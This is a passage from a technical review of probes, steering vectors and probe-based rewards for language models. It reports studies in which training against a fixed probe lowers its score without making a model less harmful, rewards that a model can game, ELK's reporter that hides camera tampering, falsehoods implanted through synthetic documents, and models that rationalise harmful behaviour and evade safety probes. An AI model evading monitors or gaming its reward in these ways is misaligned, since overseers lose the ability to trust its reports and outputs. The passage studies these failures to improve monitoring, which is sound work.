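Prompting steered best, and its lead was larger in the larger model. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the vector trained for both tasks scored 0.633, close to the prompt's 0.698. At layer 31 of the 9B model, the vector scored 0.401 and the prompt 1.072. If a concept can be described in words, a prompt is therefore worth trying before building a steering vector.

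For detection, the difference of means, the linear probe and the jointly trained vector performed best, with no statistically significant difference between them. This supports starting with the difference of means. But counting words scored 0.914, only 0.028 below the best method. Many of the concepts were topics with a recognisable vocabulary, and word counts can also pick up patterns typical of the model that wrote the examples. The results may be weak evidence about concepts such as overconfidence, which have no recognisable vocabulary.

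The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering, which agrees with Marks and Tegmark's results for logistic regression. So a failed attempt to steer along a probe's weights isn't proof that the model makes no use of the concept. Repeating the attempt with the difference of means would be a better test.

### A reply in favour of sparse autoencoders

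In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had been unfair to SAEs. They kept its instructions and its way of scoring, but changed several other things:

- *Labels:* AxBench relied on machine-written descriptions of features. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball".
- *Selection:* they required at least 50 posts per tag, discarded features with little estimated effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag.
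- *SAEs and layers:* they used sparser SAEs, with about ten features active at a time, at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B.
- *Intervention:* they held the feature at a fixed value. AxBench added the feature's vector to the activations.
- *Strength:* they chose a strength for each feature using 20 instructions, where AxBench used ten per concept.

Choosing a separate strength for each feature probably explains little of the difference. They describe this as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also report choosing the strength separately for every concept.

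With these changes, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but still scored below prompting. Feature selection seems to have mattered most. Random features with their original descriptions scored about as low as in AxBench. Less sparse SAEs worked nearly as well as sparse ones, and removing the filter for effect on the output hurt results only modestly. The researchers could not get the method to steer well on Llama-3.1-8B.

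The comparison with LoRA is not quite like for like, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that their SAEs represented best, whereas the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts. Someone who starts with a particular concept can't swap it for one that the SAE represents well. The result still shows that some SAE features steer much better than AxBench suggested, and that the quality of their labels matters.

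The examples also show why steering scores stay low. When the researchers steered towards "China" and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model described Beijing. This answer scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so 0 overall. The judge also made mistakes. With a "cavalry" feature, the model rewrote a sentence about a chicken to be about a horse, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

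### The methods side by side

AxBench gave the linear probe and the difference of means the same labels, but gave the prompt only a description of the concept. It didn't test TCAV or part localization, whose experiments used their own images and labels. The label counts below therefore show roughly how many labels each method needs, but they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Labels needed | Output | Best use | Commonest failure | Same labels in AxBench? |
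|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | About 20 for a first detector, several hundred for a good one | A score for each input | Cheap detection at scale | It detects a confound and fails on a new source | Yes |
| Concept activation vector | 30–70 concept examples, plus random ones | The share of inputs whose output rises with the concept | Testing whether an output depends on a concept | The vector mixes several concepts, or layers disagree | No |
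| Steering vector | About 100 pairs for most behaviours | Changed behaviour | Traits that affect a whole answer | It works on average but backfires on many inputs | Yes |
| Part localization | Three boxes, or one mask with newer networks | A position or outline | Finding a part that the network represents clearly | It confuses similar parts or misses thin and small ones | No |
| Prompt | None if words can describe the concept | A judgement or changed behaviour | A first attempt at detection or steering | It costs more per input when used as a detector, and depends on how well words capture the concept | No, it used a description |

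## Using a feature as a training signal

A detector can also supply the reward in further training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs, each receives a score, and training changes the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If the score comes from a probe, nobody has to judge each output. But the probe then influences which outputs the model writes, which makes the probe's errors more serious.

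### How a reward magnifies a probe's errors

Suppose a probe for good answers gives its highest score to one bad answer in 1,000, perhaps because of an unusual phrase. If someone uses the probe to check 20 answers, there is a 2% chance that they include such an answer. If a search scores 1,000 candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that the candidates include at least one such answer. Training on the probe's score is a search of this kind, and once it finds the phrase, it makes the phrase more common.

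Small errors matter as well. Write the score as s = q + e, where q is the real quality of an output and e is the probe's error, all measured from their averages. If q and e are independent and normally distributed, then

average q among outputs with score s = r² · s

where r is the correlation between score and quality. The accuracy direction that Miao and Ungar fitted had r = 0.80. With a reward that good, 64% of any rise in the score would be a real improvement and 36% would be error. The formula describes choosing among the outputs of an unchanged model, so it is probably optimistic. Training can lead to outputs unlike any that the person used to measure r.

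### Rewarding a model for repairing its false claims

In February 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire published a full training method based on probes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, to deal with its own hallucinations, meaning false claims that it states as fact. The questions called for long factual answers, for example about people's lives or court cases. Each round of training had six steps:

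1. The model answers a question.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the answer. A first probe on the copy's activations marks the stretches of text that make a checkable claim.
3. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false. Claims that score at least 0.7 go on to the next step.
4. The model being trained sees a flagged claim in a separate context. It chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
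5. The frozen copy reads this passage, and one of two reward probes scores it. For a correction, the score is the probability that the passage fixes the error without adding a new one. For a retraction, it is the probability that the passage withdraws the right claim.
6. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring passages more likely.

The original model also judges in words whether each passage is readable and specific. Unreadable passages lose reward, and vague ones earn none.

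Most of these probes are attention probes like those that Google DeepMind built for Gemini, and they needed many labels. Gemma wrote about 77,000 answers, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted about 5 million claims from them. Gemini checked each claim twice with web search, and the researchers kept a verdict only if the two checks agreed. They trained the reward probes on about 630,000 further labels for attempted corrections and retractions. The method produces rewards using little compute, but it does not learn from few labels.

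The reward probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 but can still make serious mistakes. One correction that Gemini graded as a failure scored 0.785, not far below a successful one's 0.941.

The model also learned to retract claims before it learned to correct them. Retracting is easier because it only requires withdrawing the right claim, whereas a correction has to supply a true replacement. After 60 of the 360 training steps, the share of correctly flagged claims that the model properly retracted had risen from 13% to 50%, while the share it fixed had fallen from 4% to 3%. Prasad and colleagues had prepared for this by capping the reward for retractions at 0.65 and adding a penalty that grew whenever retractions made up more than 40% of repairs. By the end of training, the model fixed 17% and retracted 36%.

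### Where the 58% reduction came from

In tests on 999 new questions, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. It used the trained model together with the probes, which flagged claims as the model wrote and picked the best of 32 attempted repairs. The average numbers of false claims per answer show how much each part contributed:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
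|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model without inserted repairs | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model that continues writing after each inserted repair | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same answers, after counting what the repairs fixed and damaged | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest contribution came from leaving the repairs in the text. A model that has just corrected itself makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer, partly because it no longer builds on the first error. Much of this effect needs no reward training, since the model before this training achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and its own repairs inserted. Someone who can't run the probes while the model is in use gets only the first 10 points of the reduction.

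With repairs left in the text, the two monitoring probes flagged 56% of all the false claims (recall), and 85% of the claims they flagged were false (precision). The model then fixed 22% of the false claims that the probes caught, retracted 36% and failed to deal with the other 42%. It therefore fixed or retracted about a third of all the false claims in these answers.

The reward gave no credit for keeping a claim, even if the claim was true and the probe had flagged it by mistake. The original model kept between 29% and 44% of these true claims, but the trained model kept almost none. As a result, the best-of-32 system wrongly withdrew or "corrected" about 0.9 true claims per answer, while it repaired 3.1 false ones. The 58% figure already accounts for these errors, but rewarding the model for keeping true claims might have prevented some of them.

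Some repairs also retracted too much. The model invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case, and then retracted both the details and its claim that the case existed. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken repair near the start caused the model to spend the rest of the answer discussing a subject while denying that it knew of it.

The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original, 63.4 compared with 63.6, so it hadn't reduced errors by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's, with the largest drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69.2 to 67.2. However, Gemini graded the results with the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels, so any consistent error in its judgements would have raised both the reward and the reported success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than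 500 examples by hand to limit this risk.

### What the cheap reward costs

Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818 with the probes and $344,064 with Gemini using web search. The probe figure is the price of 128 GPUs for 12.4 hours. The Gemini figure assumes 32,768 rewards per step at $35 per thousand searches.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels. Checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten takes about a million requests, and grading the attempted repairs took about 660,000 more. At the same price per request, the labels would have cost roughly $60,000. That is still far less than $344,064, and further training can reuse the same probes without new labels. For a short training run, though, paying Gemini for each reward could be cheaper.

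A simpler alternative is to ask Gemma itself to grade the repairs. Prasad and colleagues compared the two methods on the untrained model by generating 256 repairs for each flagged claim and using each method to choose among them. Choosing with the probes repaired 34% of the correctly flagged claims, compared with 22% when Gemma graded the repairs verbally from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's verbal grades made the model hallucinate more.

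Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, offers possible explanations for why a model doesn't use the information it has about its own errors. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers whether or not they were true, or the model may not reliably distinguish tasks that call for facts from tasks that call for fiction. The parts of the network that check a fact may also have little influence on the parts that write the answer. None of these explanations has direct evidence yet.

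### Rewards from a few dozen labels

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) is much closer to the few-label setting. Its method turns a frozen model into a judge by editing its activations. The person writes each labelled example as a question, such as whether a response meets a given criterion. The method records the outputs of the model's attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) at the last token of each question and averages them over the examples. It then uses labelled validation examples to search for the heads whose averages are most useful for judging. To score a new response, the method gives the model the same question about that response, inserts the averages at the selected heads, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

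The researchers tested the method with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is better. Random guessing would pick the better response 50% of the time.

| Method | Labelled examples per group of tasks | Better response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 0 | 72.0% |
| Examples in the prompt | 8 | 74.6% |
| Activation reward model | 12 | 76.1% |
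| Activation reward model | 40 | 76.0% |
| Activation reward model | 130 | 77.2% |
| Fine-tuning of small added weights (LoRA) | 130 | 73.6% |

Twelve examples gave most of the benefit, which was only about 4 points over asking the model directly. The small gain fits the earlier advice to try a plain prompt first. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, scored 87.6%.

The gains were much larger on PreferenceHack, a second test that the researchers built to measure known biases of model judges. In one part, GPT-4o-mini had lengthened the wrong answers. Qwen chose the correct answer in 1.4% of these pairs when asked directly, but in 78.4% with 80 labelled examples. On pairs where the wrong answer had been reformatted as a list or similar structure, its score rose from 41.6% to 68.3%.

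Length may be a confound here, as it was for the overconfidence labels, because the rule "choose the shorter answer" would probably do well on both the 80 examples and the test pairs. A judge that had learned this rule would pass the test, but using it as a reward would train a model to write short answers.

The experiments only compare existing responses and don't train a model on the reward, so they don't show how well a judge built from 12 or 80 examples would work on outputs that training has selected for high scores.

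### Higher scores without better results

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 study of robot control, measured both the score and the result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The researchers ran Octo-Base, a network that controls a robot arm, in simulation. They found sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that differed between tasks and between phases of a task, and were associated with success in a small pilot. They used these features as a reward to choose among candidate sequences of actions, without any training.

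The chosen actions had much higher SAE rewards than randomly chosen ones, but the robot didn't succeed more often. In four test episodes, Octo succeeded every time without the reward, and the researchers' own sampling procedure succeeded three times. Choosing actions by SAE reward, at random, or by random features succeeded once each.

Four episodes are too few to show that the reward did harm. If two methods were equally good, a split as uneven as four successes to one would occur about one time in seven. The evidence that the higher reward brought no benefit is also limited, but the study shows why success should be measured separately, because anyone looking only at the reward would have reported a clear improvement.

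### Training on probe scores for toxicity

A probe's score can guide training by ranking finished texts, as in Goodfire's method, or by entering the training loss directly, so that training adjusts the activations themselves. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both on Gemma-3-1B, a small model that had not been trained to behave as a safe assistant. They fitted each toxicity probe to 500 of the model's responses to toxic comments, with labels from a text classifier.

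For the ranking method, the model generated five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and the probe ranked them by toxicity. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs, then made the least toxic response more likely relative to the most toxic. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, or to 11% when the text classifier did the ranking instead. The classifier had an advantage because it had also supplied the labels and graded the results.

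For the direct method, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to reproduce toxic comments, as might happen with unfiltered text from the internet, and added a penalty:

loss = ordinary language-modelling loss + λ · p(h)

where p(h) is the probe's estimate that the activations h are toxic and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, toxic responses rose from 22% to 38%. With it, they rose to 35%.

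These results come from one training run and 100 test prompts. With 100 prompts, a share near 35% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, so the benefit of the penalty could be due to chance. Even the fall from 23% to 14% is only suggestive.

Probes could still detect toxicity after both kinds of training. After DPO with one probe, that probe had an AUROC of 0.977 and newly fitted probes reached 0.926. After training with the direct penalty, the original probe scored 0.942 and new ones 0.973, so the penalty seems to have shifted the model's representation of toxicity slightly away from what the original probe detects. Wehner and Fritz also trained with ten probes at once, but found that this had little practical benefit when a probe could be refitted.

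### Does a probe stay valid as the model changes?

Much depends on whether the model is changed by training on the probe's own score. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied changes made without using the probe. He fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models, using 450 prompts, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model (one trained on text written by a stronger model).

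The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on new prompts of the same kind, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other collections.

A short calculation shows why such a large rotation does so little damage. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC depends only on d′, the measure of separation used earlier for steering vectors:

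AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. If both groups spread equally in all directions, rotating the best direction by an angle θ away from the probe multiplies d′ by cos θ. For the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted on the model itself had an AUROC of 0.930, and the rotation was 35 degrees. The formula predicts 0.886 for the old probe, and Tsatsos measured 0.897. In all four distilled models, the old probe kept more of the separation than the angle predicts, probably because part of the rotation lay in directions that don't affect its score.

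The threshold was less stable than the ranking. At the default threshold, the probes for the base models flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, while those for the distilled models flagged 38–68%. Anyone moving a detector to a new model should therefore reset its threshold. This instability matters less when training compares rewards within a group of outputs, as in Goodfire's method, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the comparison.

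Training a model directly on a probe's score is a harder test of the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) reported experiments with two language models that readily answered harmful requests. The researchers fitted harmfulness probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts. They then trained each model for 50 steps to lower the probes' scores on its own answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

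With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' answers to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Training can lower a fixed probe's loss without producing the intended change in the model. When the researchers refitted the probes after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer and the models' general abilities stayed close to their original level.

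The form of the loss helps explain the difference. For a single linear probe with weights w and offset b, each token adds

max(0, 1 + w · h + b)

The quickest way to reduce this term is to move the activations h against w. If training moves all activations by the same amount in that direction, every score falls, regardless of the text's content. The researchers found that the activations for harmful and harmless texts did shift together and remained separable.

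Refitting the probe removes the advantage of such a shift. The researchers ran the current model over the same 1,500 labelled texts and updated the probe on the new activations, so its boundary moved with them. This needs more computation but no new labels. During training, the refitted linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees, far more than the directions Tsatsos measured after distillation.

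Refitting also worked for honesty. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe per layer and to 75% with several. After training, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, close to the values before training.

The models became less harmful, but at most 1% of their answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers contained placeholders or broken text. The training used the probe to specify what answers should avoid, but didn't specify what a good answer would be. In the honesty experiment, by contrast, the answers stayed coherent and often challenged the false premise.

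By contrast, the fixed reward probes used by Prasad and colleagues worked for 360 steps, probably because their reward depended only on the text. A frozen copy of the model read each passage, so the model being trained couldn't raise its score by shifting its own activations. After training, the probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, so the researchers no longer needed the frozen copy when the model was in use. A model could still learn to write text that the probes on the frozen copy score incorrectly, and Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might lead to this.

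Our person could start by using their overconfidence detector to rank several answers to each question, with a frozen copy of the model processing the text. The reward should also favour correct answers stated with confidence, because otherwise the easiest way to score well would be to hedge everything. Every so often, they should label 20 of the highest-scoring new answers by hand. If the average score keeps rising but the share of good answers doesn't, training has begun to exploit the detector's errors. They should then stop training, add those answers to the labelled examples, and refit the detector.

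## When the model's own mistakes enter the specification

Refitting a detector helps when it no longer tracks the feature that the person chose, but it can't correct errors in the feature itself. Suppose a model's internal representation of truth is correct for 90% of a set of statements, and a probe matches that representation exactly. The probe is then correct for the same 90%, and fitting it more closely to the model can't improve it. If the person uses the probe as a reward, training will favour the false answers that the model represents as true.

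A test score doesn't show whether a probe has inherited the model's mistakes or was fitted badly, but refitting the probe on a different sample can help distinguish the two. If the errors come from noise in a small sample, some of them will change. Errors inherited from the model will recur, but so will errors caused by confounds, so the person still has to look at the individual cases.

### Facts, model and labeller

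A statement can be true or false, the model can represent it as true or false, and the labeller may or may not believe it. The table shows a hypothetical model and labeller, each with a few misconceptions.

| Statement | Facts | Model | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True | True |
| Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two | False | False | False |
| The usual temperature for baking a cake is 450°F | False | True | False |
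| Bats are blind | False | False | True |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice | False | True | True |

If the person labels only easy statements like those about Paris and sixty-one, ten true and ten false, then a probe that follows the facts, a probe that follows the model and a probe that follows the labeller would all score 20 out of 20. They would also agree on every held-out statement of the same kind. The labels can't distinguish the three probes, just as the ally trials in Jayabahu's game could not separate the truth from the prescribed answer.

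The cake statement can rule out a probe that follows the model, because the labeller correctly marks it false. If the person trusts the "true" label on the bat statement, it pulls the fit towards the labeller's own mistake, which a reference book would correct. For the lightning statement, the label matches the model's error, so only evidence from outside both the labeller and the model can expose it.

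These cases are rare in a random sample. If the model is wrong on 10% of statements and the labeller on 5%, independently, then 20 random statements will include about two on which only the model is wrong and about one on which only the labeller is. Both will be wrong on one statement in 200. Most people would start by writing clear-cut examples, which may include none of these cases.

Even with perfect labels, a probe can learn to separate true statements from false ones only as far as the activations distinguish them. If the activations for the lightning statement resemble those for true statements in every usable respect, the probe can classify it correctly only by memorising it.

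No reference book gives the values for the first column when the concept is something like "funny". The table still applies if the first column holds what the person would say after careful thought and the last column holds their quick judgements.

### Pointing to a concept the model already has

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, distinguishes learning a concept from pointing to it. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the information about what those people value, but using it as a goal would require a rule for finding the values among the molecules. Neural networks seem to make this easier because they often represent a high-level concept such as "tree" in a simple way, for instance as one direction in their activations.

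Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. It summarises what matters about a tree to things far from it and leaves out details such as the position of each molecule. A network with limited capacity can predict more with such summaries than without them, so many different networks should compute the same ones.

Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained to predict would also end up with a simple embedding of human values. If they did, he gave only a 10–20% chance that training on human feedback would make a system use it, because feedback also reflects the process that produced it, such as people glancing at transcripts, and the mistakes in that process. For the approach to work, the labels must be good enough to single out the concept but too poor to reveal the habits of the labelling process. He warns that labels meeting both conditions may not exist.

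Having few labels could be an advantage here. Suppose a labeller is wrong about 5% of answers in a consistent way, and the model represents the intended concept correctly. With 20 labels, a probe that follows the concept will mismatch about one of them, which is little evidence for the labeller's version. With 2,000 labels, it will mismatch about 100. If the model also has a feature for what people like the labeller tend to say, the fit will then move towards that feature. The advantage is modest because 20 labels are also too few to rule out many confounds.

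In the comments on the post, Ben Pace thought the more likely failure was a model that forms its own goals and hides them until it is powerful. Wentworth thought it more likely that people would select for whatever they can measure. Wentworth's worry, rather than Pace's, applies to a probe on a frozen model, because people keep the detector that looks best to them, and a detector can look good because it shares their mistakes.

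The theory also needs more testing. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, says that work on natural abstractions has too few precisely worked examples. The 70% figure is one researcher's judgement about human values as a whole. Someone who wants a direction for spam or overconfidence can check whether the model has one.

### When the person's concept has no counterpart

Wentworth followed the post with *The Pointers Problem*, which starts from the fact that people care about things they can only infer. For example, a person who wants a stranger to be happy can see only evidence of happiness, such as a smile. In statistical terms, the stranger's happiness is a latent variable, meaning that it is part of the person's model of the world but they never observe it directly.

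Suppose an AI asks a person to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person ranks a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. An AI that learns from these rankings may come to prefer hidden killings to visible ones, because the rankings record only the person's estimate of how good each world is.

The other difficulty is that a latent variable in a person's model of the world may match nothing real. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts, neither the world nor an accurate model of it contains anything for the label to refer to. An AI could adopt the person's model instead, but would then make worse predictions.

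The practical task is often to find a concept that the model clearly has, unlike the ghost example, but milder mismatches between a person's concepts and the model's are common. The mismatch in the Othello experiment was easy to fix by labelling stones by player instead of colour, because the two descriptions carry the same information once one knows whose turn it is. Rewording cannot help when a person's concept groups cases that the model represents as unrelated.

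### Reporting what the model knows

In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* described a related problem in which the model has better information than the person. In its hypothetical example, a model predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look fine whatever happened. The model has information about the tampering, and the problem is how to train it to report what the cameras don't show.

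People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. At least two kinds of reporter could fit those answers, and *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited solutions, gives them names:

- Direct translation maps the model's variables onto the matching human ones. It would report the tampering.
- The human simulator takes only the predicted pictures and fills in everything else as a human would. It would report that all is well.

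Direct translation corresponds to the model's column in the table, and the human simulator corresponds to the labeller's. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state, because a human simulator uses only the pictures. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the pictures. If a human would put the chance of tampering at 30%, this reporter would say "tampered" 30% of the time. Its answers would vary as required but contain no information about which cameras someone had tampered with.

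ARC's argument concerns the worst case, and a linear probe is much more limited than a trained reporter. The probe can act as a human simulator only if the model's activations already contain a readable feature for what a person would say. This seems likely for language models, since pretraining is largely predicting text that people wrote. Many falsehoods that people repeat should score high on such a feature.

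Direct translation would be a great improvement when the model is right and the labeller is wrong, as with the bats. But it would still repeat the model's own mistakes, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. So even with a perfect readout of whether the model represents its answer as sound, our person would catch only some of the overconfident answers. If the model represents 40 of every 100 confidently stated false answers as true, the readout can flag at most 60.

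### Truth probes on implanted falsehoods

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models misconceptions deliberately, so they knew which statements should cause trouble. They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, and compared three methods:

- A system prompt written to be as convincing as possible.
- AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace individual facts.
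- Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treat the false fact as true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then fitted a logistic regression to the edited model's activations, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. This probe also worked on other collections of simple statements, so it was not badly fitted. For each implanted fact, they checked how often the probe classed the false version as true and the true version as false.

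After the model was either prompted or trained on documents, the probe usually rated the false version as more truthful than the true one, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Anyone who used the probe as a lie detector or a reward would therefore have favoured the false version.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics, with correct labels, and tested it on the remaining one. Each probe's training data therefore included correctly labelled examples of other false facts the model had learned.

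| Kind of false fact | Example | Standard probe after training on documents | Stricter probe after training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event after the end of the model's original training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually "true" | Missed every one |
| A plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually "true" | Missed three of five |
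| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually "true" | Detected |
| A contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | "True" less often | Detected |

Labelling known mistakes thus helped with falsehoods that contradict much else the model has learned, but not with the most plausible ones. The result for recent events is partly due to how the researchers selected them. They chose real events that were surprising, so the original model already leaned towards the false versions in which those events never happened.

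The stricter probes may also have detected something other than falsehood. Slocum and colleagues analysed one with a sparse autoencoder and found features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have detected traces of those documents. A misconception learned in ordinary pretraining would probably leave no such traces and be harder to detect.

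The standard probe classed the prompted falsehoods as true, but the prompted models often abandoned these falsehoods when another model argued against them. Models trained on documents mostly kept to the false version. A truth probe can therefore respond to what the current prompt asserts as well as to what the weights store, so calling its output the model's "belief" can mislead. A detector's score may also change when someone edits the system prompt.

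### Role-play and sincere error

Telling a model that something is true has a different effect from asking it to play someone who thinks so. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 characters, including historical figures such as Darwin. They wrote false statements that each character would have accepted, such as that the ether transmits light waves, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. This separates the character's opinion of a statement from whether it is true.

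They put the probe's scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Prompting a model to play a character changed what it said but had little effect on its representation of truth. Further training had effects of very different sizes in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Shift of the false statements towards "true" | Model defends the claim when challenged | Model reasons from the claim |
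|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that produced emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, here bad medical advice. Its shift isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers measured it on statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities. But the effect remained even though they fitted a new probe to each trained model before measuring.

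Low scores also need careful interpretation. After the light fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the characters would have accepted scored 0.43, which implies a score of about 0.38 before any training. The probe therefore already scored plausible old ideas as much less false than an average falsehood. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may partly measure how likely or coherent a statement is.

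These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose prompts did change the outputs of truth probes. The content of the prompts probably explains much of the difference. Slocum and colleagues chose the most effective of 20 prompts written to convince the model of a fact, whereas a role-play prompt describes who is speaking.

A model can also come to represent harmful behaviour as good. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained small models to behave badly on one kind of question, some of them with reasoning that presented the behaviour as protective. Probes for a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right detected the models trained without this reasoning, but few of those trained with it. When Haralambiev gave the models that reasoned this way a justification someone else had written, the probe detected them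 too. The result may therefore depend on the wording of the models' own reasoning, and it comes from a toy task. It still shows that whether a model represents a behaviour as wrong is an imperfect substitute for whether the behaviour is wrong.

### When the activations hold more than the answer

A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the activations are wrong too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open-weight models whether claims were true. For each collection of claims, they took the half on which a model was most confident and compared how well the model's stated confidence and the output of a linear probe separated true claims from false ones.

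| Claims | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Median AUROC gain, difference of means | Median AUROC gain, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 26% | +0.051 | +0.019 |
| IMDB (opinions in film reviews) | 18% | +0.008 | +0.073 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 17% | +0.021 | +0.116 |

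On TruthfulQA, both kinds of probe beat stated confidence in all 15 models. This is good news for our person, because confident errors were most common on this collection. It suggests that in many cases where a model repeats a popular mistake, its activations still distinguish the mistake from the truth.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labels and the models' stated confidence used none. Gorbett and colleagues fitted the probes on other TruthfulQA questions, so the probes may partly recognise how false answers in that dataset are written, the same problem suspected in the medical probes. The gain was small in the largest model, Llama 405B, at 0.03 for the difference of means and 0.06 for logistic regression. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the gains were 0.15 and 0.25.

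A labelled feature can correct some of a model's mistakes and repeat others. The person specifying the behaviour can't tell which from the model's answers alone. They need checked labels for examples that the model confidently gets wrong.

### Mistakes that two judges share

A natural safeguard is to ask a second model and trust a claim if both accept it. This works only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is

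p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The same formula applies to a model and a labeller. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of statements if their errors are independent, but on 2.3%, nearly five times as many, if the errors have a correlation of 0.28. Some correlation is likely because people and language models share sources, and the labeller's answers can't reveal the mistakes that both make.

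Gorbett and colleagues found that the errors of difference-of-means probes on two models had an average correlation of 0.28. The correlation for the models' own answers was 0.25, with thresholds adjusted so that answers and probes accepted equally many claims. Two probes accepted the same false claim in 9.1% of cases, compared with 13.3% for two models' answers. The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent.

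Choosing models from different developers helped surprisingly little. It lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without any labels. If a probe accepts both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", it must be wrong about one of them. But a probe that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent, so this check misses its error. The check exposed 77% of the false claims that two difference-of-means probes both accepted for simple factual statements, but only 5% for BoolQ. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that a detector is free of such errors.

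### Do human-like representations need fewer labels?

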